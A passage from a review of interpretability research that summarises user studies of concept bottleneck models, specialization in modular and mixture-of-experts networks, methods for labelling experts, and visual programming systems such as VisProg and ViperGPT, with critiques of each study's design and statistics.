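People mostly probed the accurate Blackjack model and made far more corrections to the inaccurate one, which is sensible. The rule for telling probes from corrections is rough, though, because it is based only on how the slider moved and not on whether the concept was wrong. A few people made most of the changes, while five of the 12 experts and 29 of the 52 lay people never touched a slider.

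Only 14 of the experts' 93 changes and 29 of the lay people's 243 altered the model's answer. The changes usually made the concepts more accurate, but they improved the answers of only the inaccurate Blackjack model and made those of the accurate one worse. Furby and colleagues suspect that people and models give weight to different concepts. Some of the decline may also come from people entering false values to test the model.

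Experts who intervened gave the right diagnosis 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for those who didn't. Among lay people, seeing concepts raised the share of best moves from 84.6% to 91.0% with the accurate model and from 78.1% to 81.4% with the inaccurate one (p = 0.042 in a one-tailed test). Being able to change the concepts brought no significant further gain. With 13 people in each lay group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The accurate model chose the best move 98.9% of the time on its own test data, so most players would probably have done better by copying its moves.

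### Whether the team does better

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, with 705 people in the final samples. In one experiment, 363 people classified emails as fraudulent or legitimate, using a model with six concepts such as "time pressure" and "reply request". In the other, 342 people classified sparrows as one of two species, using a model with six concepts such as "striped chest". Each person judged ten items, eight of which the model classified correctly. The researchers assigned participants to four kinds of support.

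| Support | Emails correct | Sparrows correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |
| Model alone | 80% | 80% |

On emails, people did better with any form of help from the model than without it, but adding concepts to the model's answer gave no significant further benefit. On sparrows, only the groups shown concepts did significantly better than unaided people (p = 0.016 and 0.005), but they did not do significantly better than the group shown only the answer. The best teams beat the model alone by about three percentage points. This is better than usual, since *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) notes that teams of people and AI systems frequently do worse than one of the two alone.

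Concepts helped in different ways in each task. On emails that the model got wrong, people who saw concepts they couldn't change were right 68% of the time, against 55% for people who saw only the answer (p = 0.047). The concepts apparently helped them reject the model's wrong answers. On sparrows, the significant gains came from birds that the model classified correctly, where people with concepts scored about 90% and unaided people 74%. Judging by the averages, unaided people scored roughly 70% on the birds it got wrong, while those with changeable concepts scored 60%. This difference wasn't significant, but it is a reason to doubt that the overall gain came from better detection of errors.

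People were more likely to change wrong concepts than correct ones. They changed 22% of wrong concepts and 9% of correct ones on emails, and 33% and 5% on sparrows. Changing a concept was associated with more accurate answers only on sparrows (88% correct with a change, 79% without). The sparrow concepts were also easier to judge. Two of the researchers independently labelled both sets of concepts, and they agreed on 90% of the sparrow concepts and 74% of the email concepts.

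About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Excluding them raises accuracy on sparrows to 86%, significantly better than with the model's answer alone (p = 0.049). But the groups compared are then no longer randomly assigned, and people who click on concepts may simply be trying harder. Bogani and colleagues think motivation is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because excluding the same kind of people did not produce a comparable gain on emails. The odds of a correct answer there rose a little, from 1.65 to 2.04 times those of unaided people.

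Vasconcelos and Jörke (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, offer a reason so many people never click. In five experiments, 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. How often they accepted wrong advice depended on how hard the task and the explanation were, and on how much money was at stake. On this account, people check an explanation when checking seems worth the effort. In the email and sparrow experiments, the only reward for extra effort was a £5 bonus for the five most accurate people in each group.

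These experiments were also favourable to concepts in some ways. There were only two possible answers and six concepts, and the researchers removed useful clues that the email model had no concept for, such as the sender's address. Real users would have information that the model lacks.

### Liking, trusting and understanding

Questionnaires are easier to run than these tests but are a poor substitute for them. Furby and colleagues asked their Blackjack players to rate the system's explanations. The group with the accurate model and concepts gave an average rating of 0.78 out of 1, while the group with the same model and no explanations gave 0.74.

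Confidence doesn't track understanding much better. With ECO-Concept's explanations, people's predictions for beer reviews improved by 17.5 percentage points, while their average confidence fell from 4.52 to 4.45. In the sparrow experiment, people who actively changed concepts were the most accurate, but they rated the model lower than the answer-only group did on whether it could outperform a novice (a median of 4 out of 7, compared with 5), perhaps because they had seen more of its mistakes. Overall trust scores did not differ significantly between the groups in either experiment.

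Some researchers measure trust by how often people agree with the model. The dermatology experts who did not intervene agreed with it 81.8% of the time, although it was right on only 70% of the images. Where experts intervened, they agreed with its original answer 65.6% of the time, which Furby and colleagues interpret as better-calibrated trust. But an agreement rate close to the model's accuracy does not show that the experts agreed with the model when it was right, and they may have used the sliders because they already disagreed. Among Blackjack players, agreement was higher with intervention (86.7%) than without it (77.1%), but play was not significantly better.

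Joint accuracy exposes overreliance on the AI because it counts agreement with a wrong answer as a mistake. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), an earlier study of team performance, found that explanations increased blind trust in the AI rather than appropriate reliance on it.

### When the concepts themselves are wrong

None of these studies tested people on a model with a reasoning shortcut, in which wrongly grounded concepts still produce correct answers. The inaccurate Blackjack model comes fairly close. It had learned from a deck with differently drawn aces and sevens, and it misread cards in the standard deck. But its advice was also worse, and the players could see the cards for themselves.

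Bogani and colleagues looked at sparrows that the model classified correctly despite getting one or two concepts wrong. For people who could not change the concepts, each error lowered the odds of a correct answer by 28%, which suggests that visible mistakes led some of them to reject the model's correct classification. People who could change the concepts showed no such decline. The difference between the groups was significant (p = 0.042), but neither group's effect was clear on its own. The errors were also occasional, whereas a model that has learned a shortcut can misread the same concept every time.

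Two experiments on railway safety used deliberately flawed explanations. In both, a simulated AI judged whether a person near the tracks was in danger and explained its judgement with other pictures that it supposedly treated as similar. In *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, Müller (2025) showed 33 people explanations that got either the person's action or their position relative to the tracks wrong. Participants rated the AI much lower when the position was wrong. But they rated pictures that all showed the same wrong action about as highly as pictures with a sensible variety of actions. They could see a mismatch but could not tell a misunderstanding from a useful generalisation.

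Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, tested whether 59 people would object to an AI that judged danger from the background of an image. The pictures in such an AI's explanation should all share that background. An instruction video had warned participants that too much similarity could mean the AI would fail on other images. They still rated the AI 55.0 out of 100 on average when the background stayed the same and 53.6 when it varied. Only five people clearly preferred varied backgrounds, while 14 preferred identical ones. The participants rated a simulated AI and never had to predict what it would do, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have relied on a real one.

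The usual tests could easily miss a reasoning shortcut such as the merged reading, in which the driving model reports every pedestrian as a red light. A participant who sees a pedestrian will correctly predict that the car stops. Correcting "red light" to "pedestrian" doesn't change the model's answer, and joint accuracy doesn't reveal the error either. To expose the problem, researchers would have to ask about a situation where the difference matters, such as whether the same concepts would be safe in the ambulance that ignores red lights. They could also look for concepts that users keep correcting, but people in the experiments by Bogani and colleagues left most wrong concepts uncorrected.

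## Separate sub-networks and mixtures of experts: whether splitting a network creates specialists

Concept labels, correct programs and hand-drawn boxes all take human work. Some designers hope to avoid this by splitting a network into separately wired parts, expecting each part to specialize during training. A network has *structural modularity* if it has many connections within each part and few between parts. It has *functional specialization* if each part does one distinct job. An engineer can see structural modularity in the wiring diagram, but needs an experiment to detect functional specialization.

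### Two sub-networks and two digits

Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, used a small network with two modules of 25 neurons to study how splitting a network relates to specialisation. Each module receives an image of one handwritten digit. The network must name the first digit if both digits are even or both are odd, and the second digit otherwise. This task suits specialists because each module only has to recognise its own digit and pass on a single bit, whether that digit is odd or even.

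Within a module, every neuron connects to every other. Between the modules there are 625 possible connections in each direction, and the researchers set the fraction *p* that exists. The standard measure of structural modularity, Q, is then

Q = (1 − p) ÷ 2(1 + p)

Q is 0 when all 625 connections exist and approaches 0.5 as the last ones disappear. It exceeds 0.4 only when fewer than 70 connections remain.

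Béna and Goodman measured specialization in three ways. In *probing*, they froze the trained network and trained a separate reader to identify a digit from one module's internal values. In *ablation*, they trained one reader on both modules together, then blanked out one module to see which digit the reader could no longer identify. Third, they measured how similar a module's internal values stayed when one digit was fixed and the other varied.

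They rescaled each score so that chance is 0 and perfection is 1, then took differences:

specialization of a module = score for digit 1 − score for digit 2

specialization of the network = |module 1's specialization − module 2's specialization| ÷ 2

Suppose a probe of module 1 identifies digit 1 correctly 91% of the time and digit 2 correctly 55% of the time. Since guessing is right 10% of the time, the rescaled scores are 0.9 and 0.5, and the module's specialization is the difference, 0.4. If module 2 has the two scores reversed, its specialization is −0.4, and the network as a whole scores 0.4.

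Even with Q above 0.4, all three measures showed only weak specialization, and they rose sharply only as Q approached its maximum. An engineer looking at the wiring would have seen two almost separate modules and might have named them "first digit" and "second digit", although each carried information about both digits. The value of Q at which specialization appears also varies between experiments, so designers cannot rely on a fixed threshold. *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (2021), an earlier version of the experiment, used modules with 100 neurons, and two of its three measures began to rise only when Q passed 0.49.

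Specialization was also stronger when the modules were small, and when their inputs were letters from two separate sets. It was weaker when the two digits were often the same. If both modules received both images, they divided the work only when a single module was too small to recognize both digits.

A shared output layer made the modules more specialized in general, without such extreme limits on wiring. The main result comes from a design in which each module has its own output and the more confident module decides. Often one module makes all the decisions, for which it needs both digits, while the other supplies context. Béna and Goodman concede that this could also be called a division of labour, though their measures don't detect it.

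Specialization also changed while the network was running. In densely connected networks, it collapsed as soon as the modules exchanged information. When only one digit had appeared, both modules began to specialize in it. A module's label, such as "second digit", could therefore become wrong from one step to the next.

Ablation is in principle the most direct of the three tests because it intervenes on the module. In this experiment, however, the researchers measured its effect on a reader model they trained afterwards, not on the network's own answers. The test therefore shows where the network holds information about a digit, but not whether the network uses it.

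### Specialists that the wiring does not show

Networks that were never split into parts can also contain specialists. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, looked for them with *weight masks*, which mark each connection as kept or deleted. They froze a trained network, chose one task, and trained a mask to delete as many connections as possible without hurting performance on that task. They treated the remaining connections as the module for the task.

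In a network that had learned to add and multiply, the two operations used largely different connections, especially in the middle layers. But the networks didn't reuse a module where a programmer would have. One network had to compute a + b and c + d from separate inputs, and it learned addition twice, so finding the connections for one sum would not have explained how it computed the other. When Csordás and colleagues deleted the connections needed for the first sum, accuracy fell to 20% on that sum but stayed at 94% on the second.

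A network can also divide labour without any neuron or connection being used for only one job. Suppose one job depends on a number *a* and another on a number *b*, and one neuron holds *a* + *b* while a second holds *a* − *b*. Removing either neuron damages both jobs. But the sum of the two neurons' values depends only on *a*, and their difference only on *b*, so changing the sum alone affects only the first job.

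In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) searched for such combinations in recurrent networks of 256 neurons trained on 11 neuroscience tasks. They focused on two tasks that share no computation. In one, the network responds in the direction opposite a stimulus, and in the other it reports which of two stimuli is stronger. They fitted a transformation that gathers what each task needs into its own block of coordinates. While the network ran, they applied the transformation, set one block to zero, converted the result back, and measured accuracy on both tasks.

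They were looking for a *double dissociation*, a standard of proof from the study of brain injuries. Removing the first block should harm only the first task, and removing the second block only the second:

index = smaller of the two intended drops in accuracy − larger of the two unintended drops

A negative result counts as zero. If the intended drops are 60 and 70 percentage points and the unintended drops are 10 and 15, the index is 0.60 − 0.15 = 0.45.

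In networks that use the tanh activation function, removing sets of single neurons gave an index of 0.00. The index rose to 0.37 with rotated coordinates and to 0.47 with a more flexible linear transformation. In softplus networks, removing sets of single neurons gave 0.59. A researcher who inspected the tanh networks one neuron at a time would have wrongly concluded that they had no separate parts.

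This helps only someone who already knows which two jobs to look for, because the transformation is fitted to them. The evidence from larger, pretrained vision and language models is also less direct, because Saha and colleagues did no ablation on them. They checked, for instance, whether images close together in the "style" coordinates share an artistic style. In one vision model, such neighbours shared a style 16 times as often as neighbours in the "content" coordinates did. Style information is therefore separable in that model, but only an ablation could show whether removing it leaves object recognition intact.

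### Experts without names

Many large language models split their layers on a much bigger scale. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, a layer contains many parallel sub-networks, called experts. For each token (a word or part of a word), a small network called the router gives every expert a score. The layer runs only the few experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs:

y = Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(x), summed over the selected experts

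Here x is the model's internal representation of the token, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and gᵢ is a weight the layer calculates from the router's score for that expert. If the layer selects two experts with scores of 2 and 1, a common formula gives them weights of e² ÷ (e² + e¹) = 0.73 and 0.27. Developers use this design mainly to save computation, because a layer can contain 128 experts but run only eight for each token.

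An expert has no intended output to check it against, unlike the *find* module in a neural module network, so researchers observe what it does and then label it. The main danger is that the label fits only the examples it came from. A convincing test must use new examples and check that the label covers most of what the expert does and doesn't fit neighbouring experts equally well. In a model with thousands of experts, some will match almost any description by chance.

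### Superposition in toy models

Neurons in ordinary language models are hard to label because most are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by using a different pattern across many neurons for each feature. The patterns interfere with one another, but this does little harm if few features occur at once.

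Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested whether experts reduce superposition in tiny artificial networks. Each network had to compress a list of numbers, most of them zero, and then restore it. For 20 features, an undivided network had six internal values, and a mixture had three experts with two values each. The undivided network represented ten features and the mixture a similar number, eight. Features in different experts could not interfere with each other, whereas any two features in the undivided network could.

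In a larger comparison with 100 features, mixtures of 4, 10 and 20 experts all had less superposition than an undivided network of the same size, and the mixtures with more experts had the least. The mixtures reconstructed the input numbers less accurately than the undivided network, though the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. Chaudhari and colleagues attribute the cleaner features to the small share of experts that is active at once. But that share stayed at 20–25% in all three mixtures, while the number of experts grew and each expert shrank from five internal values to one. Another of their experiments did vary the share, using one active expert out of one, two or three, and superposition generally fell as the share got smaller.

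Less superposition does not by itself produce neurons that a person can label. Chaudhari and colleagues call a feature "monosemantic" if it hardly interferes with others, even when it is spread over several neurons. Even by this definition, 461 of 1,000 experts with ordinary random starting weights had no monosemantic features. The number fell to 335 when the researchers set the router at the start to send particular features to particular experts.

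### Looking for concepts in single neurons

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, looked for the same effect in 12 real language models, six of them mixtures of experts and six ordinary. They used *sparse probing*, which measures how many neurons it takes to detect a concept. They tested 58 concepts, including parts of speech, elements of computer code and positions in a mathematical formula.

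For each concept, they collected 5,000 tokens, half of which had the property. They picked the *k* neurons, with *k* ranging from 1 to 64, whose average activity differed most between tokens with and without the property. They then trained a simple classifier on those neurons and tested it on a quarter of the tokens. If one neuron is enough to detect verbs, it may be a "verb neuron". If the classifier scores poorly with one neuron but well with 64, the network has spread the concept across many neurons.

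In the mixture models, a single neuron often detected a concept almost as well as 64 neurons did, while single neurons in the ordinary models did much worse. The mixtures with the sparsest routing scored highest. Mixtral, which runs two of its eight experts per layer, scored lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs eight of 128. To check whether size explained the difference between mixtures and ordinary models, Herbst and colleagues compared OLMoE, a mixture that uses about one billion parameters per token, with an ordinary model of the same family that uses seven billion. The mixture's neurons still corresponded more cleanly to single concepts.

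### Whether the comparison is fair

The design favours the mixture models in two ways. The probes for an expert use only the tokens that the router sent to it, while the probes for an ordinary model use all the tokens. The reported score for each concept comes from the best expert in the whole mixture model, but from the best layer in an ordinary model.

The filter is reasonable because an expert computes nothing for a token it doesn't receive, but the router may already have partly sorted the tokens by concept. F1, the score used here, depends on how common the concept is. A classifier that labels every token a verb has an F1 of 0.67 if half the tokens are verbs, and 0.95 if 90% are. If the router sends an expert mostly verbs, the expert's probe can therefore score highly whatever its neurons do. Herbst and colleagues acknowledge that the router acts as a first filter, but they describe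 no rebalancing of the tokens afterwards. An expert's neuron also has a narrower task than a neuron in an ordinary layer, because it has to pick out verbs only from the expert's share of tokens rather than from all text.

Choosing the best of many experts adds a second advantage. The numbers below follow from the models' published sizes if the router divides tokens evenly.

| Model | Experts run per layer | Candidates for "best" | Test tokens per candidate |
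|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (ordinary) | – | 36 layers | 1,250 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2 of 8 | 256 experts | 312 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 8 of 64 | 1,024 experts | 156 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 6,144 experts | 78 |

If every probe in every model had a true accuracy of 80%, the best of 36 probes with 1,250 test tokens each would still score about 82% by chance. The best of 6,144 probes with 78 test tokens each would typically score about 95%. The sparser models in the table have more probes and fewer test tokens per probe, so this selection bias could produce part of the trend towards cleaner neurons with sparser routing.

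Herbst and colleagues present the best score as an upper bound for both kinds of model. They match the models by the number of parameters active per token and use the OLMo comparison to address total size, but neither step corrects for the number of candidates. A simple correction would be to choose the best expert on one set of tokens, report its score on another, and give the ordinary model's probes the same filtered tokens. The main finding may well still hold, because it agrees with the toy models and held across all four groups of concepts, but the size of the effect remains uncertain until someone runs the comparison.

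### Labels for whole experts

If neurons within an expert are fairly clean and the router sends it related tokens, a single label might describe the whole expert. Herbst and colleagues tried to label every expert in 14 layers of three mixture models. For each expert, they searched two million tokens of text for the short snippets where its output was largest. They measured output as gᵢ‖Eᵢ(x)‖, the router's weight times the length of the output vector. The router's weight alone is not enough, because a selected expert may still add almost nothing.

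For each expert, the researchers kept the 40 strongest snippets. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, read 20 of them, along with the next tokens the expert favoured most, and wrote a one-sentence label. It then judged whether the label fitted ten of the remaining 20 snippets and ten snippets from other experts in the same layer.

Most labels had an F1 above 0.8, but a judge that accepted all 20 snippets would score 0.67. The test snippets also came from the same top 40 as the snippets used to produce the label. An average OLMoE expert processes about 250,000 of the two million tokens, so the label and its score describe the expert only when it is most active.

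The scores did expose some bad labels. One expert received a label about completing abbreviations because "i.e." appeared in 11 of its 20 snippets, but it also completed file paths and words such as "jungle" and "Answers". That label scored 0.46. Another expert predicted ordinary verbs after words like "to" and "can", but its label covered only verbs of achievement and scored 0.18.

At least one misleading label scored well. An expert labelled "Proper names and locations from non-Western cultures, especially Asian and African" had an F1 of 0.88. When Herbst and colleagues examined it more closely, they found that it responded to letter sequences such as "iy", "az" and "aw" and favoured fragments that look similar. One of the snippets it responded to most strongly mentioned the website GuruFocus.com. They concluded that the expert detects spelling patterns rather than meaning. Its label is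 the sort of name McDermott warned about, although in this case a language model chose it.

### Checking that an expert affects the answer

A label can describe when an expert is active even if the expert has no influence on what the model writes. To test for influence, Herbst and colleagues had Gemini write new sentences from the labels alone, each with a trigger word and a target word. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the expert should be active at the trigger, the second "the", and make the target, "room", more likely. A language model's score for each possible next word is approximately a sum of contributions from all its parts, so the researchers could calculate how much each expert in a layer added to the score for "room" and rank the experts by that amount.

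They did this for 30 randomly chosen OLMoE experts with 20 sentences each. In most cases the labelled expert ranked first or among the top eight. It was inactive 80% of the time on sentences written for other experts.

Both results need a baseline. OLMoE runs eight of the 64 experts in a layer, and the other 56 contribute nothing, so any active expert that raises the target's score is automatically among the top eight. An expert picked at random would be inactive for 87.5% of tokens, so 80% is no better than chance. The stronger evidence is that the labelled experts were consistently active on their own sentences, whereas a random expert would be active one time in eight. The labels therefore predict which tokens the router will send to an expert.

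Herbst and colleagues call the check causal, but it measures only an expert's direct contribution to the final scores. Later layers may cancel that contribution or depend on it in other ways, and other experts might make up for a missing one. An ablation, which switches the expert off, would show whether "room" becomes less likely without it. The researchers didn't run one, though they recommend that people who use such labels validate them with ablations.

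### Domains, tokens or tasks

Researchers disagree about what experts specialize in. Herbst and colleagues describe two camps. One, which includes the OLMoE and DeepSeek-V3 teams, sees experts specializing in broad domains such as biology or code. The other, which includes the OpenMoE and Mixtral teams, finds that experts respond mainly to particular tokens or to syntax. Herbst and colleagues argue that both views are incomplete and that experts perform narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX formulas.

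For numerical evidence, they sort the model's vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters of similar tokens and compare the clusters that an expert favours with the average for its layer. A score of 0 means that the expert matches the average, and 1 means that the two do not overlap. In OLMoE's late layers, scores were much higher with 5,000 clusters than with 10. The researchers take this as a sign that the experts handle narrow tasks, because a domain specialist should already stand out with a few broad clusters.

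That inference holds only if the broad clusters are domains, which they don't seem to be. The example given from the set of 10 clusters consists of word stems such as "analys" and "synth". Vocabulary for economics or computing forms a cluster only in the set of 1,000, so an expert in economics would also look like a narrow specialist on this measure.

A comparison of what experts receive with what they favour is more revealing. Herbst and colleagues give both scores for three experts, here with 5,000 clusters:

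| Expert | Tokens it receives | Tokens it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Closing LaTeX brackets | 0.065 | 0.349 |
| Role-playing games | 0.102 | 0.417 |
| Fragments of names | 0.176 | 0.130 |

The role-playing expert mostly receives common words such as "and" and "of", but its output favours terms such as "dungeon" and "spell". Studying only its input would suggest that it specialises in function words, even though its output suggests that it specialises in a subject. Part of the disagreement may come from some researchers studying what an expert receives while others study what it produces.

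Whether splitting a network creates specialists may also vary between models. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, trained small language models with 256 experts per layer. In some, each expert had an "anchor", a list of numbers that the router compared with the token, so that anyone could see which anchor was closest. The others used a standard router. Experts specialized about equally well with both. Ternovtsii and Bilak conclude that specialization depends mainly on the training recipe, for example on how strongly training penalizes uneven use of experts. In their models, between 44% and 54% of specialization was syntactic rather than semantic. The anchors make the router's choice traceable, but they have no names and don't show what an expert does with a token.

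### Giving experts roles in advance

Developers can also assign roles to experts before training, as the designers of module networks do. *Does Role Specialization Matter for Explanation Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts?* (Kim, Babiker and colleagues, 2026) studied a small mixture that classifies examples with two or more kinds of input, such as a screenshot of an app and a diagram of its layout. Each input has one expert that is meant to use information found only in that input. A "redundancy" expert is meant to use information the inputs share, and a "synergy" expert is meant to use information that emerges only when they are combined. Training encourages these roles by replacing one input with noise and rewarding each expert for reacting as its role requires.

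The explanations in this experiment rank parts of the input by their influence on the prediction. To test whether a ranking is faithful, the researchers removed the top-ranked parts and measured how far the model's prediction score fell, compared with removing random parts. They also compared keeping only the top-ranked parts with keeping only random ones. In both tests, a larger gap means a more faithful explanation.

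Some versions also had a penalty for *overlap*, which applies when different experts represent the same examples in similar ways. The results are for the app screens:

| Version | Gap when removing parts | Gap when keeping parts | Examples correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither roles nor penalty | 16.5 | 13.5 | 52.1% |
| Roles only | 13.2 | 8.8 | 52.7% |
| Penalty only | 17.5 | 10.0 | 52.1% |
| Roles and penalty | 29.1 | 16.2 | 52.1% |

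With roles alone, the explanations scored somewhat lower on faithfulness than without roles. Roles combined with the penalty gave the best results. On hospital records and on film posters with plot summaries, adding the penalty to a model with roles also widened both gaps.

The size of the benefit is uncertain. Each result is an average of three training runs, and the gap of 29.1 has a standard deviation of 11.4. Kim and colleagues also tried 18 values for the strength of the penalty and chose the one that gave the most faithful explanations on separate validation data. The versions without a penalty didn't have this advantage.

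Those scores concern the ranking of inputs, not the names of the experts. To test the names, the researchers used artificial data for which they knew the right expert, and measured how much of the router's weight that expert received. With four experts, an even split would give each 25%. On data that required combining both inputs, the synergy expert received only 16% without the penalty, even though training had encouraged that role. With the penalty, its share rose to 27%, and the redundancy expert's share on its own kind of data rose from 26% to 40%. Even then, most of the weight in every test went to experts whose names didn't match the data.

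## Programs written by a language model

In Kim and colleagues' model, giving experts roles before training did not ensure that they performed those roles. Developers can instead take models already trained for a stated job, such as finding objects in photographs, and use them unchanged. A language model then writes a short program that calls these models, or *tools*, in a suitable order. *Visual Programming* (Gupta and Kembhavi, 2022) presented an early system of this kind, VisProg, which edits images and answers questions about them. *ViperGPT* (Surís, Menon and Vondrick, 2023) presented a similar system whose programs are ordinary Python code.

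### From a question to a running program

Gupta and Kembhavi gave GPT-3, a general language model, a few instructions with matching handwritten programs, followed by a new instruction, and GPT-3 wrote a program for it by following the examples. ViperGPT's language model, Codex, also receives a description of each tool, including its inputs and outputs. Neither language model receives the image.

One of ViperGPT's examples is a picture of two children and eight muffins, with the question "How many muffins can each kid have for it to be fair?" With shorter variable names, Codex's program is:

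    muffins = image.find("muffin")
    kids = image.find("kid")
    return len(muffins) // len(kids)

It runs as follows:

1. *find("muffin")* calls an object detector, GLIP, which marks eight muffins.
2. *find("kid")* calls the same detector, which marks two children.
3. *len* counts the items in each list, giving 8 and 2.
4. The "//" sign divides 8 by 2 and drops any remainder, so the answer is 4.

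### What the design guarantees

Surís and colleagues write that their approach "guarantees faithfulness by construction". This is true of the steps, because the computer ran these three lines and got 4 by dividing 8 by 2. A reader can also see that Codex took "fair" to mean an equal split that ignores leftovers, and can change the last line if that is wrong.

The design also avoids training the parts together on final answers, which is a major reason why the modules of a neural module network fail to do what their names suggest. GLIP learned to locate objects from its own training data, and nothing adjusts it afterwards to make up for mistakes elsewhere in the program. Surís and colleagues cite unfaithful modules as one reason for not training the parts together.

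A separately trained tool can still be inaccurate, however. If GLIP mistook a bread roll for a ninth muffin, the program would divide 9 by 2, drop the remainder and answer 4 as before, so anyone who checked only the answer would miss the miscount.

### Tracing an error to a line

VisProg saves a picture or a value for every step, so a person can look for the step where an error began. Gupta and Kembhavi did this for about 100 examples of each task. On GQA, the dataset of questions about photographs, the most common cause of error was a wrong program, which affected 16% of the examples. On sentences about pairs of photographs, the weakest part was the tool that answers simple questions about an image. Gupta and Kembhavi estimated that a better tool could raise accuracy by up to 24 percentage points.

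Language models have since become better at writing programs. In *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) inspected 100 examples from each of three datasets, with programs written by the newer model DeepSeek-V3. They found that most errors came from the vision tools and very few from wrong programs.

Chen, Vergari and Zhao (2026), in *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?*, used the same kind of tracing to explain why ViperGPT did well on one task and badly on another. They gave it images with three coloured shapes and asked whether all objects of the same shape had the same colour, and it was right 96.6% of the time. It was right only 19.7% of the time when it had to add two three-digit handwritten numbers. GPT-4o had written one program for each task, and both were correct. The addition program begins by calling a detector to find the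 digits, and in three sample images the detector failed to pick them out properly.

The fault therefore seems to lie in one identifiable line, which would be hard to establish for an ordinary network. But three images are weak evidence, and Chen and colleagues did not count how often the detector failed or how many errors arose in later steps. They also tried a weaker code-writing model, CodeLlama-13B, which wrote wrong programs for both tasks, and accuracy on addition fell almost to zero.

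Knowing that a program is correct is not enough to predict how well the system will work. ViperGPT's accuracy on images with three shapes was only 50.4% when Chen and colleagues replaced the vision-language model it calls with another of similar size.

Saved steps may also help users get better results. Gupta and Kembhavi inspected the steps and reworded instructions that had failed, for example by replacing "item" with "kitchen appliance". The F1 score for naming people and objects in pictures rose from 63.7 to 75.7, and the share of correct image edits from 59.8% to 66.4%. They did not compare this with rewording done without seeing the steps, so some of the gain may come from a second attempt.

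### What stays hidden

A reader can check the program that Codex wrote but not why Codex wrote it, and so cannot be sure how Codex will interpret "fair" next time. Each tool is also an ordinary neural network, so the log shows that GLIP marked eight muffins but not why it marked them.

A more serious gap arises when one tool can answer the whole question by itself. ViperGPT's *simple_query* tool passes a question to BLIP-2, a general model that answers questions about images. Codex could have written a one-line program that sent BLIP-2 the entire muffin question. That program would be perfectly faithful but would explain almost nothing about how the system reached its answer.

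Khandelwal, Pavlick and Sun (2023), in *Analyzing Modular Approaches for Visual Question Decomposition*, tested how much ViperGPT depends on BLIP-2. In the original results, ViperGPT beat BLIP-2 alone by an average of 8.7 percentage points on two datasets, but its developers had selected different tools for each dataset. When Khandelwal and colleagues supplied the full set of tools for every dataset, ViperGPT scored an average of 0.8 points lower than BLIP-2 alone.

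They then removed tools and measured how much of its performance ViperGPT kept on questions with free-form answers. With BLIP-2 as the only tool, it kept 95%, counting the better of two prompts for each dataset. Without BLIP-2, it kept 84%. BLIP-2 is evidently the only tool ViperGPT needs for most of its performance, although a program that calls only BLIP-2 may still split a question into several smaller ones. To judge how much a program explains, a reader has to check how much of the question each call passes to a tool.

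Sometimes the program shown did not produce the answer. Stanic, Caelles and Tschannen (2024), in *Towards Truly Zero-shot Compositional Visual Reasoning with LLMs as Programmers*, found that ViperGPT's published code uses BLIP-2 to answer the question whenever a program fails to run on GQA. *PropTest* (2024) describes such fallbacks as a general feature of visual programming. They are reasonable engineering, but a log has to record when the system used one.

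Some of the system's knowledge is also in the prompt, which a reader of the program doesn't see. ViperGPT's prompt for locating objects from descriptions included 16 handmade examples, with advice such as "clothing requires returning the person". When Stanic and colleagues ran the published code, it scored 60.5 on overlap with the correct boxes if the prompt included these examples and 46.7 if it didn't. Surís and colleagues had reported 72.0. Part of the drop from 72.0 to 60.5 may come from the language model, because Codex was no longer available and Stanic and colleagues had to use GPT-3.5.

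### Right answers from wrong programs

Stanic and colleagues describe a program for finding "the second person from the right". It sorts the people from left to right and then takes the second in the list instead of the second from the end. In a photograph of three people, these are the same person, so the faulty program still gives the right answer, but it picks the wrong person when there are four.

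Wrong programs that give right answers can be common. In *Visual Unit Tests for More Robust Visual Programming* (Panagopoulou, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), people checked 100 programs that had answered GQA questions correctly. They judged 33% of the programs to be wrong, and 23% needed major rewriting. CodeLlama-7B, a small model from 2023, wrote the programs, so the share is probably lower with current models. The error analysis by Wan and colleagues can't show whether it is, because it looked for the causes of wrong answers and would not count a wrong program that gave a right one.

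Panagopoulou and colleagues propose testing a program on new images before trusting it. A language model writes descriptions of test images with the expected answers, and an image generator draws them. A useful test for the example above would be a picture of five people in a row. The system runs several candidate programs on the tests and keeps the one that passes most often. This reduced the number of programs that were right for the wrong reasons by 40%. The tests need no human labels, but their reliability depends on the quality of the generated pictures and of the vision tools that interpret them.

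### Tuning the tools on final answers

Ready-made tools make mistakes, and developers usually have labels only for the final answers. Wan and colleagues used these labels to improve VisProg's tools. This is difficult in the original system because each step passes on only its most probable result, so developers cannot calculate during training how a small change in a tool would affect the answer. Wan and colleagues' method passes on the probabilities instead.

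One of their examples asks whether there is a laptop or a chair made of plastic. The program finds both objects and asks a vision model about each one. The probability of the answer "yes" is then:

p(yes) = 1 − (1 − p(laptop is plastic)) × (1 − p(chair is plastic))

The laptop in the picture was plastic, but the untuned model gave this a probability of 0.30. After tuning, the probability was 0.99, and the final answer was correct.

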